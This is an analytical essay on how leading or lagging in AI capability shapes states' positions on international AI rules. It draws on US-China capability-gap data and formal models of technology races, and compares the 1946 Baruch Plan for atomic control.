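# How leading or lagging in AI shapes what states want from international rules

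## What leading and lagging mean in AI, and the puzzle about rules

Governments have argued about international rules for artificial intelligence at a series of summits since 2023. A widely accepted claim about those talks is that states that are behind in the technology put development before regulation because they want to catch up, while states that are ahead want fewer constraints because a constraint could make them lose their lead. If both parts of the claim are true, the states whose consent matters most have reasons to refuse the same agreement, even where they fear the same dangers. The United States and China seem to fit this pattern. According to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), both kept racing to build more powerful models while voicing concerns of their own.

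The opposite is about as easy to argue. A state that is ahead could use rules to lock in its lead. It might propose that every state stop where it is, or back safety requirements so expensive that only its own companies can meet them. A state that is behind could use rules to slow the leader down while it catches up. On this reasoning, leading and lagging states should both favor regulation. This argument and the previous one both assume that a state wants to hold or improve its place, yet they reach opposite conclusions. Because that assumption can support either conclusion, it explains little by itself. Testing the claim requires knowing how far behind a given state is and what sort of rule is being considered.

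### Leader, follower and distant state

Much of the literature uses *laggards* for every state behind the leader, which groups together countries in very different positions. The *leader* is the state whose developers hold the frontier, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time. In 2026 that is the United States. A *follower* is behind but close enough to hope to catch up, which in 2026 chiefly means China. A *distant state* has no realistic prospect of reaching the frontier soon, and most countries are distant states. There is little reason to expect followers and distant states to want the same rules, because a follower that accepts limits may be giving up a chance at first place that a distant state does not have.

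One way to measure China's lag is by how long Chinese developers take to match what an American model could already do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, rates models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The model data behind that average end in December 2025. Later tests give a similar range. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, in areas such as cybersecurity and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The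 strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

Other figures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. These figures don't conflict with a gap of seven or eight months, because when the best models score close together, a few percent can be most of a year. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference of about 5%. But OpenAI's o3, released more than seven months earlier in April, had already scored 146.8. The example is rough, since the scores carry error bars of a few points. Months are the more useful unit because a government weighing a treaty needs to know how long it has before its rival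 catches up.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model beat the top Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of front-end coding tests, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint exercise by British and American government institutes, found that the model was well behind in hacking. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved writing attacks on browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. A defence ministry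 would probably care more about these results than about front-end coding.

By late November the gap looked more likely to widen than to close. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who expected the company's interval between major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. American companies had also become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and this had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese company. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026)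 put the possible lag at up to nine months.

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Counted by owner, China's share was even smaller, at just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate. Domestic production will not close the gap soon, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. But the United States also depends on a foreign supplier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost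 every leading AI chip.

No other country is close to either of them. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in large AI computing clusters. Europe's developers include the French company Mistral, whose Medium 3 model, released that month, scored about 12 points below o3 on Epoch AI's index. That gap is wider than the one between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India fall somewhere between follower and distant state, and several of them would object to being called distant. States further from the frontier are easier to classify. The German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2025) describes a group of emerging economies, including Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Chile, that develop AI applications while relying on foreign investment, technology and regulation.

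### Why a shared danger may not produce agreement

If the American and Chinese governments both believe frontier AI could do enormous harm, each stands to gain from an agreement that lowers the risk. It is not obvious why their ranking in AI should matter.

Whether a country leads or lags matters if governments care about *relative gains*, meaning gains measured against a rival's. A treaty that left both the United States and China safer and richer could still look like a defeat to Washington if it let China catch up.

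Safety work can also delay a release. The *safety-performance tradeoff* is the choice between making a technology safer and making it stronger or ready sooner. If a company with a seven-month lead spends three extra months testing a model for dangerous behaviour, the delay equals nearly half its lead. Not all safety work involves this tradeoff (a model that reliably does what its users ask is both safer and easier to sell), but some does, and formal models of technology races start from that choice.

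*Free-riding* means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising the same restraint. If the United States and China limited their largest training runs, a country outside the agreement would face less danger from their systems and could gain on them while they held back. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement among China and the NATO states, and a non-signatory, previously far behind, that obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. Such a state might catch up quickly, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Finke therefore recommends that members be able to leave the agreement on four months' notice.

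*Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, as when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Without it, a leader that slows down has to trust its rival to do the same. States once saw such inspections as a serious intrusion on their sovereignty, and Finke attributes their later acceptance of them to a strong belief that nuclear war would be intolerable. The paper assumes that a strong belief in AI danger would work in the same way. If that assumption is right, the common claim may overstate the importance of rank, and what a government wants from AI rules may depend more on how frightened it is.

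### Three kinds of rule

People who say a country is for or against "AI regulation" may mean any of three things. The first is *domestic regulation*, which a state imposes within its own jurisdiction. The second is an international rule that binds everyone equally, such as a safety test that every developer in every country must run before releasing a model. The third is a *freeze*, an agreement that stops everyone where they are and so preserves the existing ranking. If only rank mattered, we would expect roughly the following.

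| | Leader | Follower | Distant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Dislikes it | Dislikes it | Can afford it |
| Equal international rule | Depends on where the rule bites | Depends on where the rule bites | Likes it, if it brings protection at little cost |
| Freeze | Likes it, if it can check compliance | Dislikes it | Safer, but shut out |

The common claim is most convincing for domestic regulation, because the state that adopts it bears the cost and its rival does not. A distant state has few developers to burden, and its rules fall mostly on products that foreign companies sell there. It may still hold back for fear of losing investment or access to those products.

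An international rule that applies equally to everyone changes the calculation because it also restricts the rival. A leader that would never impose a three-month testing period on its own companies might accept one that also delayed the follower. But equal wording can have very unequal effects, so a state's support for a rule is likely to depend on where the limit falls. Finke uses the example of a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so a high ceiling would hold back American companies and leave Chinese ones with room to grow. A follower should therefore favor that ceiling, while a leader should resist it. An expensive licensing procedure would instead burden Chinese companies more, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller income. Epoch AI estimates that China's six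 leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

The leader's half of the claim should fail for a freeze, because the leader keeps first place and loses only the chance to extend its lead, while the follower gives up its hope of catching up. But governments also act on where they expect to be, which weakens this prediction even if a freeze can be verified. A follower that expects the gap to grow might prefer a freeze now to a worse position in two years, and the figures for chips give China some reason to expect that. A leader that expects to pull further ahead has good reason to keep going. Some limits also fall short of a freeze. Finke points out that a ceiling on computing power would not stop progress, even if it were lower than what companies already use, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

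The American chip rule of November 2026 is one country's law, and much of its burden falls on another country's companies, so it fits none of these categories. A government can strongly oppose limits on itself while supporting limits on its rivals, so the claim about leaders only makes sense if it refers to limits on the leader.

### What would count against the claim

A leader that sought binding limits on itself would be the plainest counterexample. The limits would have to be binding because a government gives up almost nothing by signing a declaration of principles, and they would have to apply to the leader itself for the reason just given. A self-interested leader may want a freeze, so proposing one would be weaker evidence than proposing a rule that would shrink its lead.

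A laggard that regulated before the leader would count against the other half. The European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024, is the obvious candidate. Countries much further from the frontier are a less demanding test because they have less development to give up.

A state changing its position while its rank stayed the same would also count against the claim, because rank could not explain the change. The 2025 AI summit in Paris may be an example. Sixty-two countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. GIGA reads the refusal as a shift by both countries from leading the international discussion of AI safety to prioritizing national security and domestic legislation. The United States was the leader in AI before and after that shift, and Britain was not the leader at either time, yet both moved in the same direction. The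 statement was not binding, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Regulatory style does not follow rank very closely either. GIGA places the United States and China together among the countries that favour light regulation, which fits the claim. But the same group includes Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is close to the frontier, while France, Germany, Japan and South Korea are in a more cautious group. The grouping is coarse, and it concerns domestic rules more than treaties. Even where a state's behaviour fits the claim, rank may not be the reason. A leader that refuses a treaty may be protecting its lead, but it may also doubt the danger, distrust international bodies or be listening to its own companies.

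## What models of technology races predict for leaders and followers

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a state refuses international rules to protect its lead or because it doubts the danger. Formal models can't reveal a real government's motive, but researchers can use them to change one factor at a time, such as the size of the lead or the harm a disaster would cause, and work out whether the best choice for the leader or the follower changes. In most of these models, researchers look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

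### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Much later work builds on this model, and the teams could also be states. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, which is the simplest form of the safety-performance tradeoff. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

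A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e, called *enmity*, is how much the team loses by not being the winner. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, but its AI would work safely with a probability of only about s − D, so that is also what overtaking is worth. Staying second is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team then gets 1 − e. The second team overtakes only if

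s − D > s(1 − e)

which is the same as s > D/e. So the leader cuts its safety to D/e, the highest level at which the second team has no reason to overtake. If D/e comes to more than 1, the leader can afford every precaution.

With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 leaves the leader's safety at 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 lowers that chance to 25%, and a lead of 0.8 removes it. The second team also benefits from being further behind, with its payoff rising from 0.05 to 0.15 as the lead widens from 0.2 to 0.6. It loses in either case, and losing safely is better for it than a disaster.

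Applying this model to a treaty contradicts both halves of the common claim. If inspectors could make both teams take every precaution, the leader would still win, with payoffs of 1 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower. Both teams would do better than they would by racing at any lead below 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements only briefly. The result depends on their assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, which leaves the follower with no chance of winning and therefore nothing to give up by signing.

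In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed that assumption in a model of two states. They added a parameter called *decisiveness*, which sets how reliably the better performer wins. At zero, each state is equally likely to win, and as decisiveness rises without limit, the results approach those of the earlier model. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states have less reason to cut corners when luck largely determines the winner.

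The early history of the atomic bomb is one of their illustrations. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that they could build a bomb, and American spending shifted from safety towards performance. The example is suggestive at best, because the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness.

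The danger also depends on what rivals know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states do know their own capability. If they also learn their rival's, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or discover that they are close and drop their precautions in order to win. Openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main illustration, secrecy becomes safer once decisiveness passes 6, the value at which a performance lead equal to a tenth of the full range of precautions gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

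Secrecy intensified the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building as fast as it could. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

For AI, this affects how much inspectors should be allowed to see. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes successive frontier models fairly well. If so, inspections showing that the United States and China are closer than they thought could make both less careful, unless an agreement already bound them.

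### When a follower gambles

In the model with perfect information, the follower never wins by cutting corners, but its threat to do so makes the leader careless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied when states would deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. A follower does so if enmity is high and it is close enough to the leader to have a real chance of winning. If enmity is only moderate, or the follower is not very capable, it holds off unless it catches up. A follower far behind would be risking a disaster for almost no chance of first place.

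This gives some support to treating followers and distant states separately. It also means that narrowing the gap can reduce the shared risk. When enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, catching up removes the follower's need to gamble. China, seven or eight months behind and in open rivalry with the United States, looks more like this capable follower than like a distant state. A government in that position would presumably be reluctant to sign a rule that prevented it from gambling, though the model is about deployment, not treaties.

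There is some experimental evidence that falling behind makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often.

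The evidence is not strong. The two researchers preregistered predictions about the level of risk and players' attitudes to risk, and the data supported neither. The finding about position came from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just played safe, the effect of position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The opponent's previous move was a better predictor, since players tended to answer an unsafe choice with one of their own. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about dangers that rivals share.

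A shared danger can make the leader hold back without any treaty. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, and they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk grows with the gap. The paper compares two outcomes, racing by both firms and *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing down. Only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, only pacing is when it is high, and both are in between.

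Here, the firm that is behind always develops at full speed, which adds no danger because the risk depends only on the most advanced technology in existence. The leader goes a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the two firms are level, both hold back, provided they are not already too far past the safe point. In practice, this pacing would resemble the high ceiling on computing power that Finke discusses.

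A leader that fears disaster enough will give up its lead for its own benefit, which is close to the reverse of the common claim about leaders. But the leader has to be able to see the follower's work. When Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its newest work for a fixed time, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm could build up a larger lead before its rival responded. This is a realistic problem because AI companies do have unreleased models.

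### Would either side pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each choose to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant work. Four variables decide the answer:

- the capability gap, which sets the leader's chance of winning
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (a safe loss is as good as a safe win) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
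- the cost of losing control of the AI, C, measured against the value of a safe win
- the technological uncertainty, σ, which sets how easily the state that is behind could win anyway.

C can be more than 1, which means a disaster can be worse than losing to the most hated rival. The 2013 model did not allow this.

In the model, each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues base the assumed 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

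The model has four possible outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In "Trust", each state does what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. In "Safe Harmony", a catastrophe would be so harmful that both pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.

Subversion matters most here because the leader pauses while the follower races. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the winner's advantage is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7. Both states race below that range and pause above it. Within the range, racing while the leader pauses raises the follower's chance of winning from 10% to about 33%, which is enough to justify the risk. The leader could restore its 90% chance by racing too, but it prefers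 to pause because racing would raise the overall chance of catastrophe from about 5% to 15%.

If the two states are level, Subversion does not occur under the same formulas. Both states race when C is below about 1.6, and both pause when it is above 8.9. In between, each does whatever it expects the other to do. When one state has a clear lead, the problem is therefore persuading the follower rather than establishing mutual trust.

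In the model's formulas, two states that both pause have the same chances of winning as two states that both race. When both pause, one of them still eventually gets superintelligence, safely, and with these numbers it is the leader nine times out of ten. The moratorium therefore works much like a freeze, so it isn't surprising that the follower is the one to hold out.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about both sides. For the sake of argument, they assume what would make a state want to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. They argue that under these assumptions a race is very dangerous for everyone in it. A rival would have good reason to attack a project that would leave it defenceless. The builder could lose control of a system more powerful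 than an army. Even a successful project would give a few people at home enough power to overwhelm a democracy.

They conclude that the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state does best by matching its rival's choice to race or hold back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

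In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition for telling the two apart. Let A be the value of getting there first, B the value of getting there second, c the cost that each state bears if anyone rushes, and x the chance that a careful state still beats a rushing rival. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

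(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and otherwise a coordination game, in which both states holding back is stable but both racing is stable too. If first place is worth 1, second place 0.3 and a careful state has a 20% chance against a rushing one, the dividing line is a cost of 0.21. So the dispute between the two readings is mostly about how large the danger is compared with the prize.

Both of these models treat the two states as identical, which I think explains most of their disagreement with Subversion. A follower that holds back alongside the leader will probably stay second. Whether it would rather gamble depends on how bad second place is, and giving both states 10 for mutual restraint assumes that second place is as good for the follower as first place is for the leader.

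Fear of a shared disaster does not guarantee enough caution either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each of two rivals fully counts its own losses from global ruin but ignores the equal loss it would impose on the other. As a result, they deploy earlier than would be best for the two together, though they may still wait a long time.

### What each side would accept

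A state will join an agreement only if it expects to do at least as well inside it as outside. This *participation condition* has to hold for both the leader and the follower.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in means of verification, worked out when it would hold for a leader. They set the value of an agreement between equals at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. A state that could win a race with probability P, and that values victory at U, should prefer the agreement if

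U × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × P < 1

In their example, victory is worth 1.5, an equal agreement is worth 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A state would sign if its chance of winning were below 74%. A leader with an 80% chance would refuse unless it put the risk at about 17% or more. But racing would be worth only 1.08 to that leader, so the follower could win it over by offering terms slightly better than equality. The follower has room to make that offer because racing is worth just 0.27 to it.

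Here the leader resists an agreement, whereas in Subversion the follower does. The two papers differ more in the agreements they consider than in how they view states. Aarne and Petrie consider an agreement that makes the two sides equal, so the leader would lose its advantage. The moratorium that Roussel and colleagues consider keeps the ranking, and the follower would have to give up its hope of changing it.

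A single example can show both refusals. It is constructed here, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Winning safely is worth 1 to either state, losing safely is worth 0.3 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the two race, the leader wins with probability 0.8. Racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and an agreement would remove it. The value of racing is then

Leader: 0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.688

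Follower: 0.8 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.352

The 0.8 in front of each bracket is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. The two states' expected payoffs from a race add up to 1.04. An agreement would give them 1.3 to divide, which is the sum of the payoffs from one safe win and one safe loss.

| | Leader gets | Follower gets | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.688 | 0.352 | |
| Equal split | 0.65 | 0.65 | Leader |
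| Freeze | 1 | 0.3 | Follower |
| Freeze, with 0.2 passed to the follower | 0.8 | 0.5 | Neither |

The leader rejects an equal split and the follower rejects a freeze, but any division that gives the leader a share of between 0.688 and 0.948 would suit both. An observer who saw only the two refusals might wrongly conclude that neither state wanted rules.

The simple agreements are easier to reach when states fear a race more. If both states put the risk of a race above about 24%, the leader accepts an equal split. Above about 32%, the follower accepts a freeze. At the original 20% risk, a follower that gave itself less than about an 11% chance of winning, which is roughly the position of a distant state, would also accept a freeze because it has so little to lose.

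If neither state sees any risk, racing is worth 0.86 to the leader and 0.44 to the follower. These add up to 1.3, the same total as an agreement, so no agreement can make both better off. If only one state sees the risk, both can still expect to gain from an agreement, but the terms change. For example, if the follower believes in the 20% risk and the leader believes in none, the leader will accept only an agreement that gives it at least 0.86. A government that doubts the danger can therefore demand better terms, which gives a government that fears the danger a reason to hide its fear.

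### How well the assumptions hold

Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own. The bargaining example is simpler than their model, so it needs at least as much caution. It assumes two states that each act as one person, a single prize, a risk that both can estimate, and benefits that they can divide.

A state's leaders and companies have interests that can differ from those of the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years, which can reward choices that are bad for the country over a longer period. Companies do most of the work of building AI, and the firms that Fudenberg and Koh describe care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms which also cared about harm to society would find it easier to hold back. A government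 that listens mainly to its AI companies may therefore be harder to bring into an agreement than one that thinks mainly about its population.

There are also more than two states. Armstrong and colleagues found that when capabilities are public, each extra team adds to the danger. In the bargaining example, an agreement removes the whole 20% risk, which is only possible if nobody outside it keeps racing. If an outsider's racing left half of that risk in place, the gain from agreeing would fall from 0.26 to 0.13.

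The assumption that the race has a single prize matters even more. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence would have to bring a very sudden jump in military power to give anyone a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Abraham and colleagues add that a country might benefit from coming second and learning from the first, and that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models. Agreement becomes much easier if second place is nearly as good as first, so a leader that tells everyone the winner will take all makes its own treaty harder to negotiate. In the example, if the value of a safe loss rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the leader accepts an equal split and the follower accepts a freeze.

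Nobody knows the risk of catastrophe. One model assumes 15% and another 10%. Both figures are judgements based partly on surveys of researchers, and the conclusions are sensitive to them. In Aarne and Petrie's calculation, a leader with an 80% chance of winning changes its position on an agreement when its estimate of the risk rises from 10% to 17%, and reasonable people's estimates differ by more than that. States would also have to guess how much of the risk a given agreement would remove.

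The assumption that the benefits can be divided is probably the weakest. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to treat such a race as bargaining over shares of the benefits, because the winner might gain a great deal of power very quickly. Dividing the benefits is also harder when states care about relative gains. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a weight. Under this definition, giving the follower better technology makes the leader less secure, even if the technology costs nothing to provide. If the weight is 1, any gain in one state's security is an equal loss in the other's, and both can be better off only by avoiding a catastrophe.

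Some benefits are easier to share than military power. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader could also offer chips or access to its markets. But the follower has to believe that the benefits will continue after it has given up the race, and the leader has to believe that the follower really has given it up. Companion work to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this kind of problem as one of verified restraint between countries. If the leader provides the benefits at the start, the follower can take them and cheat, but if they come at the end, the leader may by then be so far ahead that it no longer needs the follower's consent.

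## The Baruch Plan of 1946: a leader's offer that its rival refused

Governments faced this problem of timing in 1946, when they first tried to put atomic weapons under international control. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international authority. The Soviet Union, which was building its own, refused. The common claim predicts that a follower would refuse to stop, but not that a leader would propose binding limits on itself. How much the American offer counts against the claim depends on what each side would have had to give up, and when.

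### The American monopoly

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and that month Stalin launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. American officials disagreed about how long their lead would last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium needed for a bomb. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

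In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the State Department began working out what to propose there. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) gave the department a detailed plan in March, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The document is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who oversaw it.

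The consultants did not think inspection would be enough. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own all the world's uranium and other raw material for bombs, and to run every plant that could have a military use. Countries could still operate power stations with fuel from the Authority. This would make cheating easier to spot, because any national bomb-fuel plant would be a violation and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

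The report proposed that the Authority spread its plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. But the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of the process, and the consultants set no date for it to stop making them. Oppenheimer and the other consultants recognised that the American monopoly also included knowledge, and that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's work.

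### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report, but he kept most of it. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, his one major change was to add enforcement. The consultants had deliberately left it out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted fixed penalties that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto.

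He explained why in his speech of 14 June 1946, which is reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. Baruch thought that left too little time for a long debate. The *response window* is the time a state has to react after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the rival's gain becomes decisive. It matters for almost any treaty of this kind.

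Baruch also said that once a control system was working and the punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full know-how. This sequence came from the March report, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch made it worse for Moscow by seeking to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, with no equivalent American disclosure at that point.

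Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. His draft treaty would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months of taking effect. Governments would have had six months from the treaty's start to pass laws punishing violators, and the veto would have stayed. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) shows him still defending the same order. He accepted that inspection could supplement a ban but argued that control made no sense until states had agreed on the ban itself.

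### Who gives up what first

On paper, the American and Soviet plans had much the same goal, that no country would hold atomic weapons, but the difficulty was what would happen if the process stopped halfway.

| | United States is left with | Soviet Union is left with |
|---|---|---|
| American order | Its bombs, its know-how and new information about Soviet uranium and plants | No bomb, and fewer secrets |
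| Soviet order | Its know-how, but no bombs | Whatever bomb programme it had managed to hide |

The order of stages the United States proposed amounted to a freeze during the transition and a promise of equality afterward. The United States could walk away after the first stages having given up very little, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding "whether we want to continue to play the game".

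Soviet officials also had reason to fear that Americans would use a survey of Soviet mines and plants as a list of targets. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

The Soviet order was just as unattractive to Washington. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before inspectors could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American scientists would have kept their experience, so the country could probably have built new bombs faster than any other. But the US army was shrinking after the war, and many officials thought only the bomb could deter a Soviet invasion of Europe.

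Both governments proposed binding international rules, but each ordered the steps so that the other would take the first serious risk. We can't infer much from either position about whether a state favors regulation in general.

### The vote and the Soviet test

By the end of 1946 the two sides had moved closer on inspection. Stalin told an American journalist in October that strict international control was necessary, and Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the one major disagreement left in the commission's report was over whether punishments could be vetoed. On 30 December the commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

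The veto probably mattered less than the time spent arguing over it suggests. Wallace, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, all thought it was irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, regardless of how the Council had voted.

Under the report, the treaty would list the steps towards full control, and the Atomic Energy Commission would decide when each was complete. Ten of the commission's 12 members had just voted for the American plan. If the Soviet government doubted that the United States would ever reach the last step, it had little reason to let that majority decide. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American".

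Talks dragged on without result, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) notes. The American monopoly had already ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The test came five years after Bush and Conant gave their four-year estimate and seven years before the date in the war plan, and it surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. By 1959 it had more than 10,000 atomic and hydrogen bombs.

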